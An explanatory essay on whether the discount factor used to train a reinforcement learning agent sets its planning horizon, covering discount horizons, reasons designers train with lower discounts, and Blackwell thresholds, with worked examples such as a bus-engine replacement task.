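# Does the training discount factor set a learned agent's planning horizon?

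## What is a discount factor, and what would it mean for an agent to have one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot body, and receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Since an action now can affect rewards much later, the designers must decide how much a later reward counts relative to an earlier one. They usually do so with a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a reward one step away counts for 99% of what it would count for now, and a reward two steps away counts for about 98%.

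A person who discounted the future this way would be impatient. The discount factor is part of the training procedure, though, so it takes some argument to show that an agent trained with it is impatient to the same degree.

### States, actions and rewards

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, sets out the usual framework. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and the environment is in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action, and in current systems the policy is usually a neural network.

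*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses an example small enough to check by hand. Each period, a maintenance manager either keeps or replaces a bus engine, which has low or high mileage. Keeping a low-mileage engine earns 1, and half the time the engine has high mileage by the next period. Keeping a high-mileage engine earns only 0.2, and the mileage stays high. Replacing the engine costs 0.5 and guarantees a low-mileage engine next period. A manager with a high-mileage engine must therefore decide whether to lose 0.5 now, instead of earning 0.2, in order to earn more later.

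How that decision comes out depends on the discount. The quantity that the agent should maximise, on average, is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, and the reward k steps ahead has weight γᵏ. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from that state under a given policy, and a value function is a table or formula that gives this value for every state. With γ = 0.9, the best policy in Rawat's example keeps a low-mileage engine and replaces a high-mileage one. Under this policy, the low-mileage state is worth 5.34 and the high-mileage state is worth 4.31. In the high-mileage state, the manager pays 0.5 for a replacement and has a low-mileage engine next period. That engine's value of 5.34 is discounted to 4.81, and subtracting the 0.5 gives 4.31.

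If we solve the same equations for other discount factors, we find that the best policy replaces the worn engine when γ is above about 0.61 and runs it for ever when γ is below that. Discount factors of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.999 all lead to the same behaviour here, so someone watching a perfect manager could not tell which of them the manager was using.

An agent seldom knows the odds in advance, so it has to estimate values from experience. It could wait and add up the rewards that follow. Many algorithms instead add the reward just received to γ times their current estimate for the next state, and move the old estimate towards that sum. Training one estimate on another in this way is called bootstrapping. The learned value function is often called a critic, especially when a separate policy network picks the actions. The learning calculation includes γ whether or not anyone thinks of it as part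 of the goal.

Training is usually divided into episodes of limited length, such as one play of a game or one trip through a maze. The environment resets after each episode, and reward that would have come later does not count. Other tasks have no natural end, so an agent that earned a reward of 1 at every step would have an infinite return without discounting. With a discount factor γ below 1, its return would be 1/(1−γ).

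### How far ahead a discount factor reaches

That last expression, called the discount horizon, is also the usual way to convert a discount factor into a number of steps. At γ = 0.99 it equals 100, so an endless stream of equal rewards, once discounted, is worth as much as 100 steps of the same rewards without discounting. A second measure is the half-life, the delay k at which a reward has lost half its weight. Solving γᵏ = 0.5 gives k = ln 0.5 / ln γ.

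| γ | Discount horizon | Half-life | Weight left after 1,000 steps | Discount horizon at ten actions a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 6.6 steps | about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 1 second |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | about 0.00004 | 10 seconds |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | about 0.37 | 100 seconds |

Small differences in the first column produce large differences in the others, since each extra nine in γ makes the discount horizon ten times longer. In real time, these horizons can be short. An agent that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has a discount horizon of ten seconds and a half-life of about seven, and a reward 100 seconds away keeps 0.00004 of its weight. To give the same agent a discount horizon of one hour, or 36,000 steps, the designers would need a γ of about 0.99997. The horizon in seconds also depends on how often the agent acts. At twenty actions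 a second, a γ of 0.99 gives a horizon of only five seconds, and a ten-second horizon requires a γ of about 0.995.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes an "effective horizon" far beyond which the agent neglects rewards. Rewards lose weight gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward at that distance still has 37% of its weight.

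A reward with a tiny weight can still influence what an agent does, depending on what competes with it. An agent that actually values reward at γ = 0.99 would give up a reward of 1 now for one 1,000 steps away only if the later reward were larger than about 23,000. But if nothing nearer is at stake and reaching the distant reward carries no penalty, the agent should still pursue it, because it is worth more than no reward. The planning horizon (how far ahead a consequence can lie and still change what the agent does) can therefore extend well past the discount horizon, even for an agent that follows its discount exactly.

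### Impatience, or a chance that the task ends

Researchers interpret γ in two ways. One is as a preference for getting reward sooner. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 when it reaches its goal. At γ = 0.99, the reward is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the faster route is better. The half-life at this γ is about 69 steps, so an agent offered a reward of 1 now or 2 later should wait for the 2 if the delay is shorter than that.

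On the other reading, later reward keeps its full value, but the task might end before the agent reaches it. If the task has a probability of 1−γ of ending after each step, the chance that it is still running after k steps is γᵏ, so the agent can expect to collect γᵏ times the reward available then. Adding these expected rewards over all steps gives the discounted return again. The discount horizon is then the average length of the task, which is 100 steps if the chance of stopping at each step is 1%.

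The two readings give the same formula, so no calculation inside the original problem can separate them, but they imply different behavior when the agent gets new information. Suppose it learns that the task will certainly run for another 1,000 steps. An agent that discounted only because the task might end should now stop discounting over those steps, while an impatient agent has no reason to change anything. The survival reading also doesn't fit an agent trained in a simulator that runs every episode to a fixed length, because those episodes have no 1% chance of stopping at each step.

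Under the survival reading, a single γ assumes that the risk is constant and known. Fedus and colleagues, following earlier work by Sozou, show that an agent unsure how high the risk is should discount differently. Under one natural assumption about its uncertainty, the weight on a reward after a delay t is 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. This hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, and it fits the measured choices of people and animals better than a constant rate does. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would choose the larger sum if the two dates were 365 and 366 days away. A constant discount rate cannot produce that switch, because each extra day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) makes the general point that a subject with a constant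 hazard rate who prefers one of two rewards will make the same choice if the offer comes again later. So an agent could have a definite attitude to delay that no value of γ describes.

### Four things that are easy to run together

In economics, as Rawat explains, the discount factor describes a person's intrinsic willingness to trade present for future consumption. In reinforcement learning, it is often a setting that the user tunes. To suppose that a trained agent inherits the discount factor used in training is to treat that setting as a fact about the agent. Understanding what this involves requires distinguishing between several things that are all called "the horizon".

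A discount factor can describe what an agent's designers want. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2019) distinguishes a performance metric, by which people judge the agent, from a learning metric, which the agent optimises. The performance metric is often a plain sum over a limited time, such as the total score in five minutes of an Atari game. The discount factor in the performance metric is the evaluation discount factor, which is 1 for a plain sum.

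The training discount factor is the γ inside the learning algorithm, and it is usually lower than the one in the objective the designers care about. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives 0.99 as the most common choice for many control tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and notes that in most applications the objective of interest is the undiscounted total. In such cases, designers use the lower value mostly to make learning work, not to express a view about the future.

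The end of an episode also limits which future rewards count, but it excludes later rewards entirely, whereas a discount reduces their weight gradually. With γ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, a reward 49 steps from the start keeps 61% of its weight, and a reward that would have come at step 51 has none. Some algorithms partly make up for this by estimating the rewards that would have followed. Training can combine no discount with very short episodes, or a heavy discount with very long ones.

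Finally, there is the finished agent's time preference, the rate at which its choices give up later reward for earlier reward. We can measure this as we would in a person, by offering a smaller reward soon or a larger one later and finding the point at which the choice flips. Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi develop algorithms for finding the range of discount factors an agent might have. Often a range is the most we can infer. For example, if a bus manager replaces worn engines and otherwise acts perfectly, we can infer only that the manager's γ is above 0.61.

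Rawat distinguishes between a training phase, in which an algorithm updates the agent's parameters, and an execution phase, in which the policy is frozen and acts. A frozen policy network takes in an observation and outputs an action, and γ need not appear anywhere in that computation. So it isn't true by definition that the training discount factor fixes the finished agent's time preference. If it still governs the agent's choices, it does so through its effect on the network's parameters during training.

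### Not caring and not foreseeing

People may call a trained agent short-sighted when it passes up a large reward that lies far ahead, but there is more than one possible explanation. The agent may have a time preference, meaning that it gives distant reward less weight. Another explanation, which doesn't involve a time preference, is that nothing the agent learned connects its present action with that reward, perhaps because its value estimates are poor or because it never reached the reward in training.

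Two managers might keep a worn bus engine for different reasons. The first discounts at γ = 0.5 and knows exactly what a new engine would bring, but the gains come too late to justify the cost. The second discounts at γ = 0.9 but wrongly believes that replacement engines arrive as worn as the old ones. If the earnings of a low-mileage engine rise from 1 to 1.5, the first manager starts replacing engines, because the later gains are now large enough even at γ = 0.5. The second still keeps the worn engine, because this manager expects any replacement to have high mileage too. Correcting that belief would change the second manager's decision.

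The same tests are harder to run on a neural network, because we can't tell most agents a fact and expect them to use it, but the logic still applies. If an agent ignores a distant reward, we can make the reward larger, bring it nearer, or train the agent until it predicts the reward reliably, and see which of these changes its choice.

An agent may also do things that pay off only in the far future without predicting the payoff. A manager who follows the rule "replace engines at high mileage" without knowing why does as much for later earnings as one who has calculated the payoff. We therefore have to define the planning horizon by what changes the agent's behaviour. If new engines stopped earning more than old ones, the manager who had calculated the payoff would stop replacing engines, but the one following the rule would carry on.

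## Why do designers train with a discount they do not mean?

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, aimed to maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. They still included a discount factor, γ, in the algorithm, but they "treat it as a variance reduction parameter in an undiscounted problem". Their evaluation discount factor was therefore 1, while they trained with whatever value made learning go best.

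Other researchers also tune γ like any other setting. In one test in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), researchers drew 2,000 random combinations of settings for each of five simulated robots, picking γ from four values between 0.95 and 0.999 just as they picked the learning rate. *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026) reports a similar sweep, in which γ = 0.9 earned the highest average reward but made training somewhat unstable. According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the discount would ideally come from the task, but with neural networks a lower γ usually gives much more stable performance than γ = 1, even if the objective has no discount.

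Tuning can lead designers to set γ to 0. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that search for solar cells with a high predicted efficiency. At γ = 0.99, three algorithms earned about as much reward as a random policy. At γ = 0, all three improved substantially, so the researchers used 0 for their main experiments. They suggest that a high γ had shrunk the part of the learning signal that depends on the action, but say their runs don't establish the cause. Since they chose 0 based on these training results, the choice probably doesn't reflect a view that later rewards are worthless.

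### Why distant rewards make learning noisy

To improve a policy, an algorithm has to find out which actions led to more reward than usual. It could run an episode, add up the rewards that followed an action, and make that action more likely if the sum was high. But the sum also depends on every later action and on luck. Schulman and colleagues write that the effect of one action is confounded with the effects of the others, and that the problem gets worse as the time horizon grows.

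Suppose an action raises reward by 1 within the next few steps and has no effect after that, and each reward in a 1,000-step episode carries independent random noise with a variance of 1. The undiscounted sum then has a variance of 1,000, or a standard deviation of about 32, which is much larger than the effect. The algorithm would need about 4,000 trials to estimate the average sum to within a standard error of 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the noise at a delay of k steps shrinks by a factor of γᵏ, and the total variance falls to about 1/(1−γ²), or 50. The algorithm then needs only about 200 trials, and the discount barely reduces the effect because the effect comes early. Real rewards aren't independent of each other, so the actual saving will differ.

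Discounting cuts down noise from distant steps, but it also introduces bias. If an action's effect came 1,000 steps later, the discount would nearly erase it, however many trials the algorithm ran. Schulman and colleagues describe this trade-off with a "response function", which measures how much an action changes the expected reward a given number of steps later. Discounting roughly drops the responses well beyond 1/(1−γ) steps, which does little harm if the action's effects have died away by then. Their method has another parameter, λ, that also reduces this noise, but it introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate, while a γ below 1 does so even with a perfect critic.

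They then looked for the values of γ that worked best. These were between 0.96 and 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart, and between 0.99 and 0.995 for a simulated two-legged robot learning to run. The robot's episodes lasted up to 2,000 steps of a hundredth of a second each, or twenty seconds, while the best discount horizons were one to two seconds. Such a short horizon can be enough because a robot that puts its foot in the wrong place will generally stumble within a second or two.

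### How small errors in value build up

An algorithm can avoid much of this noise by bootstrapping. But its value estimates also have errors, and errors in the next state's estimate carry over into the current state's.

If every one-step calculation is off by up to ε, a state's value can be wrong by ε plus γ times the error in the next state's value. Errors from later states add up in the same way, so the total can reach ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), or ε/(1−γ). *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) proves a bound of this form for an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. An error of 0.01 per step can grow to 0.1 at γ = 0.9, to 1 at γ = 0.99 and to 10 at γ = 0.999.

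An agent chooses between two actions by comparing their values, and the difference between those values may hardly grow as γ approaches 1, even though the values themselves do. Errors that stay in proportion to the values can therefore become large compared with the difference. In Rawat's example of the bus engines, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the value of a low-mileage engine from about 5 to about 50, but the advantage of replacing a worn engine now, over keeping it for one more period, rises only from 0.23 to 0.29. So errors of 0.01 per period are too small to reverse the manager's choice at γ = 0.9, but they could reverse it at γ = 0.99.

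### Fewer policies to choose from

Jiang and colleagues also give a more general reason to plan with a low γ. They distinguish the evaluation discount factor, γ_eval, from the training discount factor, γ, which the planner uses and which they call the "guidance" discount factor. Their agent estimates from data how likely each action is to lead to each state, then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were right. They score this policy in the real task, using γ_eval. The "planning loss" is how far its score falls below that of the best possible policy, measured in the state where the gap is largest.

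Setting γ equal to γ_eval gives no loss if the estimates are perfect. But when they come from limited data, a lower γ can do better because it reduces overfitting, which here means choosing a policy that looks best only because of chance patterns in the data.

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise by counting the policies that are optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities, with the states, actions and rewards held fixed. At γ = 0 there is exactly one, as long as each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. For example, a bus manager with γ = 0 always keeps the engine, and no data about engine wear, however misleading, could change that. As γ increases, the set gains policies and never loses any. If the highest reward isn't available in every state, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where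 |A| and |S| are the numbers of actions and states. Jiang and colleagues call this "almost all" of them, which is generous for small problems. With ten states and two actions, the theorem guarantees 256 out of 1,024.

The set never loses a policy as the discount factor grows, because a policy that is optimal at some γ is also optimal at any larger γ′ in a slower version of the same world. In the slower world, the state often stays the same for another step and otherwise changes as before. With the right chance of staying put, every policy's value in the slower world at γ′ is the same multiple of its value in the original world at γ, so the same policy is still the best. For γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.99, the state has to stay put about 91% of the time, and every value becomes ten times larger.

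Theorem 2 turns this into a limit on the planning loss. Suppose the agent has seen n outcomes of each action in each state, and rewards lie between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

loss ≤ R(γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + (2R / (1 − γ)²) · √( ln(2|S||A||Π| / δ) / 2n )

where |Π| is the number of policies that Theorem 1 counts at γ. The part before the plus sign is the cost of being short-sighted, and it disappears when γ reaches γ_eval. The part after it is the cost of trusting imperfect estimates. This cost grows with γ, both because 1−γ gets smaller and because there are more policies to be misled into choosing, and it shrinks as n grows. So the γ that minimises the limit will usually lie somewhere in between, and it moves up as the agent gets more data.

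The formula is much too loose to use for picking γ. With ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and 20 outcomes of each action, its upper bound on the loss at γ = 0.9 is above 170 (at 95% confidence), but no policy in this task could lose more than 100. The theorem gives the direction of the effect, and we need experiments to learn its size.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random tasks with ten states and two actions, and fixed γ_eval at 0.99. For each task, they gave the planner datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 recordings of random behaviour, each recording ten steps long, and generated 1,000 datasets of each size. They tried discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and noted which gave the smallest loss. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in nearly every individual task, but the average stayed between roughly 0.4 and 0.65, far below 0.99. Even with 50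 recordings, or about 25 observations of each action in each state, a discount factor below γ_eval still worked best.

I would not expect numbers that low in every task. In these random worlds, each action can lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly and a short-sighted planner loses little. A planner with a γ of 0.5 would do very badly in a task with one decisive reward at the end of a long corridor.

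The same pattern appears when the agent has an accurate model but too little time to search it. Jiang and colleagues tested a planner that simulates possible futures in a game of collecting rocks, where episodes usually last hundreds of steps. They varied how many steps ahead it simulated, up to 20. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as they raised the number of simulations from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

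### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

A lower γ works by preventing overfitting, and *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that in some cases it is equivalent to using a more familiar regularizer. A regularizer is anything added to a learning algorithm to discourage it from fitting chance patterns in the data, such as a penalty on large parameter values.

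Their result concerns the simplest kind of bootstrapping, in which the algorithm changes its estimate V for the current state in proportion to r + γV′ − V, where r is the reward and V′ is the estimate for the next state. Multiplying this by γ_eval/γ and rearranging gives

(γ_eval/γ)r + γ_eval V′ − V − ((γ_eval − γ)/γ)V

An update with the lower discount factor is equivalent to one with the higher factor, slightly larger rewards and a penalty on V² that pulls the value estimate V towards zero. For example, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 is the same as keeping it at 0.99, multiplying rewards by 1.1, reducing the learning rate by about 9% and adding a penalty of 0.05 V². Both versions produce exactly the same sequence of network parameters.

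So we can correctly say either that the algorithm that trained the critic discounted at 0.9, or that it discounted at 0.99 and penalised large estimates. This makes it harder to treat the γ in the code as a fact about the agent's preferences. But the critic's estimates give distant rewards just as little weight under either description.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on random grids of sixteen squares. Lowering γ made value estimates more accurate when data was scarce. As expected, it helped more when the data covered the states evenly, because the penalty applies to a state only as often as that state appears in the data. An ordinary penalty on the parameters, with γ left at 0.99, worked about as well, so in that setting designers could have had the benefit without lowering γ. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) discusses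 two other substitutes, building in prior knowledge about the task and planning only over policies that sometimes act at random.

### A lower γ as pessimism

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns entirely from a fixed set of recordings. It may wrongly conclude that an action missing from the recordings is excellent, and it can't try the action to find out. Designers therefore often build in some pessimism about whatever the data doesn't cover.

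Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that lowering γ is a form of pessimism. If an adversary could move the agent to the worst possible state with probability ε at every step, the agent should count the ordinary future at (1−ε)γ instead of γ. The adversary's contribution is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't affect the choice of action. Planning with the adversary at discount factor γ therefore gives the same policy as planning without it at (1−ε)γ. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 corresponds to about a 4% chance of disaster at each step. This resembles reading the discount as a chance that the task ends, except that designers assume the disaster to keep the agent cautious, not because they believe in it.

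In practice the effect can be very large, in either direction. Hu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on 50 recordings of moderate quality plus varying numbers of recordings of random behaviour. The scores below are for TD3+BC, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Each score is an average over three training runs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Random recordings added | Score at γ = 0.99 | Score at γ = 0.95 |
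| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 45.7 |
| 50 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |

With clean data, the lower γ lowered the score by about ten points. With enough bad data, the robot walked when trained with the lower γ but hardly moved forward with the higher one. With another algorithm, COMBO, the lower γ reduced a simulated running robot's score whether or not the data was noisy, but it helped two other robots a great deal.

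Hu and colleagues also tried an algorithm without the usual safeguards for training on fixed data. On a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen, it scored 3.6 at γ = 0.99 and 97.1 at γ = 0.95. On a task of moving an object to a new place, it failed at both values. They describe the discount as a coarse tool because it makes the agent equally pessimistic about every state and action, and the best purpose-built methods do better.

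### When a short horizon costs little

Designers have to weigh all of these benefits against the loss from ignoring later reward, which depends on the task. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive a limit on this planning loss that depends on how much the agent's actions can change which state comes next, and on how much better it is to be in one state than another. They measure the loss relative to the Blackwell discount factor, the threshold above which every discount factor gives the same optimal policies. If actions have no influence on the next state, an agent that considers only the current step loses nothing. Recommending a product might be like this, if today's recommendation doesn't affect what the customer will want tomorrow.

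Lefebvre and Durand are mainly interested in agents that can't observe the full state of the environment, which is the usual situation outside simulations. An agent that can't tell two states apart can't plan a route from one to the other, so patience helps it less. They generated 10,000 random tasks with ten states and made some of the states indistinguishable. The fewer states the agent could distinguish, the lower the Blackwell discount factor tended to be. When all ten looked alike, γ = 0 worked as well as any higher value.

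They also trained agents to balance a pole on a cart while adding noise to the sensor readings. They used PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a policy and a critic together in small steps, and tried five discount factors from 0 to 0.98. With clean readings, 0.98 did best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise the agents learned nothing at any discount factor. The experiment covered one simple task with ten agents per setting, so it illustrates the theory more than it confirms it.

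### Simulated robots, and reasons beyond noise

The theorems above mostly concern small tasks or simple algorithms. Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) ran the most careful test on neural networks in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They trained simulated robots with PPO, set the critic's discount factor to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, and judged the agents on undiscounted reward in episodes of at most 1,000 steps. As in most implementations, the policy update was not discounted. They averaged every result over 30 runs and tuned the learning rate separately for each setting. The best discount factor was always below 1, and using 1 usually lowered performance, even though it matched the undiscounted score.

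Noise was part of the reason. Standard PPO trains its critic on long sums of actual rewards. When Zhang and colleagues used bootstrapping instead, so that only the next step contributed noise, agents trained at γ = 1 improved in four tasks, but values below 1 still worked better. They then gave the critic more samples of what could happen next from each state, which should reduce noise further. At γ = 0.99 the results were roughly as expected, but at γ = 1 performance became significantly worse in four of six tasks. The extra samples included states the critic had never trained on, so its estimates for them were apparently poor.

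Their explanation is that long horizons are harder for a network to represent. To test this separately from noise, they removed the discount and had the critic predict the plain sum of rewards over the next H steps. When the network learned only the horizons up to H, the best H was usually shorter than the full episode. When they made the network learn all horizons up to 1,024 steps but used only the prediction for H, the full length was almost always among the best choices. Shortening H no longer made the network's learning task easier, so it no longer helped.

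Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in a noiseless chain of 100 states that they could solve exactly. When 30 random features described each state, the best achievable fit to the true values became worse on average as γ increased. They don't claim that this holds in every task. Still, it means that more data might not be enough to make γ = 1 the best setting, although it would be in the theory of Jiang and colleagues. The network might also have to represent long-run values better.

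### Rules of thumb

In practice, designers seldom calculate any of these trade-offs. They try a few values, copy the value that others have used, or apply a rule. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *XQCfD*, train simulated robot hands and arms with the help of expert demonstrations. They introduce γ in the standard way, as part of the definition of the task, and state that the aim is to maximise discounted reward. In an appendix, they compute it from the length of an episode, T:

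γ = 1 − 5/T, but never below 0.95 or above 0.995

Putting this into 1/(1−γ) gives a discount horizon of one fifth of the episode, with a minimum of 20 steps and a maximum of 200. A 500-step episode gets γ = 0.99, so at the start, a reward at the end counts for about 0.7% of its undiscounted value. The maximum takes effect at 1,000 steps, so an agent with 5,000-step episodes would have a discount horizon of only 4% of the episode. Palenicek and colleagues judge most of their agents by how often they complete the task and the rest by how quickly they complete it, and neither measure includes this γ.

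The rule comes from *TD-MPC2* (2023), which notes that it gives the customary discount of 0.99 for a common set of control tasks with 500-step episodes. The rule therefore extends existing practice to other episode lengths. *AdaGamma* (2026) takes a more ambitious approach and lets the algorithm learn a different discount for each state. The main difficulty is keeping the learned discount from destabilising training.

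*TD-MPC2* also trained agents on many tasks at once and gave each task its own γ according to the rule. Such an agent has no single training discount factor that could serve as its time preference. If it adopted the γ values used in training, it would have to become more patient whenever it moved to a task with longer episodes.

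## If training worked perfectly, would the agent act on that discount?

Suppose training always produced the policy with the highest discounted return from every state, despite noise, scarce data and inaccurate critics. The agent would then be as impatient as its training discount factor implies whenever it had to choose between a sooner reward and a later one. But many tasks contain few such choices, and in those tasks agents trained at very different discount factors can behave identically.

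### A task where the discount makes the difference

Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, use a task with a single decision. In state 0, the agent can go left for an immediate reward of 1, or right for a reward of 2 after five time steps. Either way it comes back to state 0 and chooses again, for ever. Suppose both loops last five steps, with the 1 arriving on the first step of the left loop and the 2 on the last step of the right loop. The larger reward then comes four steps later than the smaller one. Since both loops bring the agent back at the same time, it only has to compare the two rewards, and it should go right when

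2γ⁴ > 1, which means γ above about 0.84.

At γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth 0.82, so the agent goes left. At γ = 0.9, it is worth 1.31, so the agent goes right. Always going left earns 0.2 per step, while always going right earns 0.4. Designers who trained at 0.8 but cared about undiscounted reward would get an agent that collects half the reward it could.

Here γ is a time preference, and we could measure it by changing the size of the later reward. An agent that is optimal for γ = 0.8 switches to the right loop when the later reward exceeds 1/0.8⁴, or 2.44. At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 1.04.

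Naik and colleagues conclude that, for algorithms that pick the action with the highest discounted value, the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved". Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, complains that most papers obscure this by writing the optimal policy without a γ, as if it were the same for every discount factor.

The length of the loops matters too. If the left loop took three steps, the agent could collect the 1 more often, and it should go right only when γ is above about 0.94. If the left loop took two steps, going left would earn 0.5 per step, and going right would be a mistake at every discount factor. Someone who thought that both loops took five steps might see the agent go left and call it impatient, even though going left earns more per step.

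### When nothing nearer competes

Suppose the task contains only one reward, 1,000 steps away, and moving carries no penalty. At γ = 0.9, an optimal agent heads for the reward even though its discounted value at the start is only about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The agent also takes the shortest route, because each extra step reduces that value by 10%, whether the reward is ten steps away or 1,000.

The same holds for every γ above 0. The agent is myopic, meaning it ignores reward beyond the current step, only when γ = 0. So even perfect training at a low γ would give the agent a strong time preference but no fixed limit on how far ahead it plans.

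Even a tiny cost per step can change the agent's behaviour, though. Suppose a reward of 1 is 1,000 steps away, each step towards it has a small cost, and staying put is free. An agent that doesn't discount makes the trip if a step costs less than 0.001. At γ = 0.99, the reward is worth only 0.00004 at the start, while the discounted costs add up to about 100 times the cost of one step, so the agent stays put unless a step costs less than about 0.0000004.

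A nearby reward competes with a distant one only if taking the nearby one puts the distant one at risk. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a task in which the agent can collect both a small reward close by and a jackpot further off. If the jackpot is always available, it is efficient to pick up the small reward on the way. If the jackpot disappears after a time limit, the agent may have to get it first and come back for the small reward.

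All of this assumes exact arithmetic. The 32-bit numbers common in neural network training round 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ to zero, and an agent whose critic stored that value as zero would have no reason to walk towards the reward rather than wander. It might look as if it didn't care about the reward, but rounding would have caused a failure of foresight. With exact arithmetic and the same γ, the agent would walk to the reward.

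### When more patience changes nothing

The two-choice task has a Blackwell discount factor of about 0.84. An agent trained at 0.85 has a discount horizon of less than seven steps, yet it acts exactly like one trained at 0.999999. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) prove in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* that every task with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell discount factor below 1.

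The proof uses the fact that, for any fixed policy, the value of a state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it can cross zero only finitely many times between γ = 0 and γ = 1. There are also finitely many policies to compare, so there is a last crossing, above which the ranking of the policies never changes.

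The threshold can be higher than it first appears, because it has to exclude ties. One of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples includes a choice between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 8/3 on the next step followed by a loss of 16/9. The delayed option is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = 3/4 and is below 1 everywhere else. An agent trained at exactly 3/4 could therefore choose either option and still be optimal, although a fully patient agent would take the immediate 1. Because of this tie, the task's Blackwell discount factor is 3/4.

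Lefebvre and Durand convert the threshold into a number of steps by substituting it for γ in 1/(1−γ). The resulting horizon is a property of the task rather than the agent. For the two-choice task, it is 6.3 steps.

A single discount factor can also be high enough for many tasks. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows this for reasoning problems given to language models. Each problem has a limited length and its own threshold below 1, and for any finite set of problems, a γ above the largest threshold preserves the undiscounted optimum in all of them. The discount then only breaks ties between policies with the same total reward, favouring the one that gets its reward sooner.

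### How high is high enough?

Designers who want a patient agent would like to know the threshold before they train. Naik and colleagues point out that it depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance for a new task. The threshold is difficult to determine even with a complete description of the task, according to Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. They found by experiment that it was about 0.83 in one grid-navigation task. In three families of tasks, it had no simple relationship to the number of states or to a constant in the reward.

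Small changes in the rewards can move the threshold a long way. If the later reward in the two-choice task were 1.0001 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 0.84 to about 0.999975. Going right would still be marginally better in the long run, but a slight discount would reverse the choice.

*Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) shows how bad the problem can get when the rewards are whole numbers. In one version of its example, the agent can do nothing, or take a reward of −1 to toss a coin. If the coin lands heads, the agent moves on and tosses again with no penalty, and if it lands tails, the agent goes back to the start. After ten heads in a row, the agent reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever.

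A patient enough agent should keep paying, because it will eventually win the prize. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the discounted value of the prize must be at least 1,024 to justify the payment of 1. That requires a γ of about 0.99903, or a discount horizon of about 1,034 steps. An agent trained at 0.999 would never toss the coin. If the prize required twenty heads, the agent would need a discount horizon of about a million steps, since each extra head required roughly doubles it.

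Allamigeon and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the discount horizon needed to guarantee the patient policy. For any task with eleven states (the number in the ten-toss version), probabilities that are multiples of one half, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, a horizon above about 3.8 million steps is enough. But many such tasks need a horizon of only a few steps, and designers can't use the bound to identify them.

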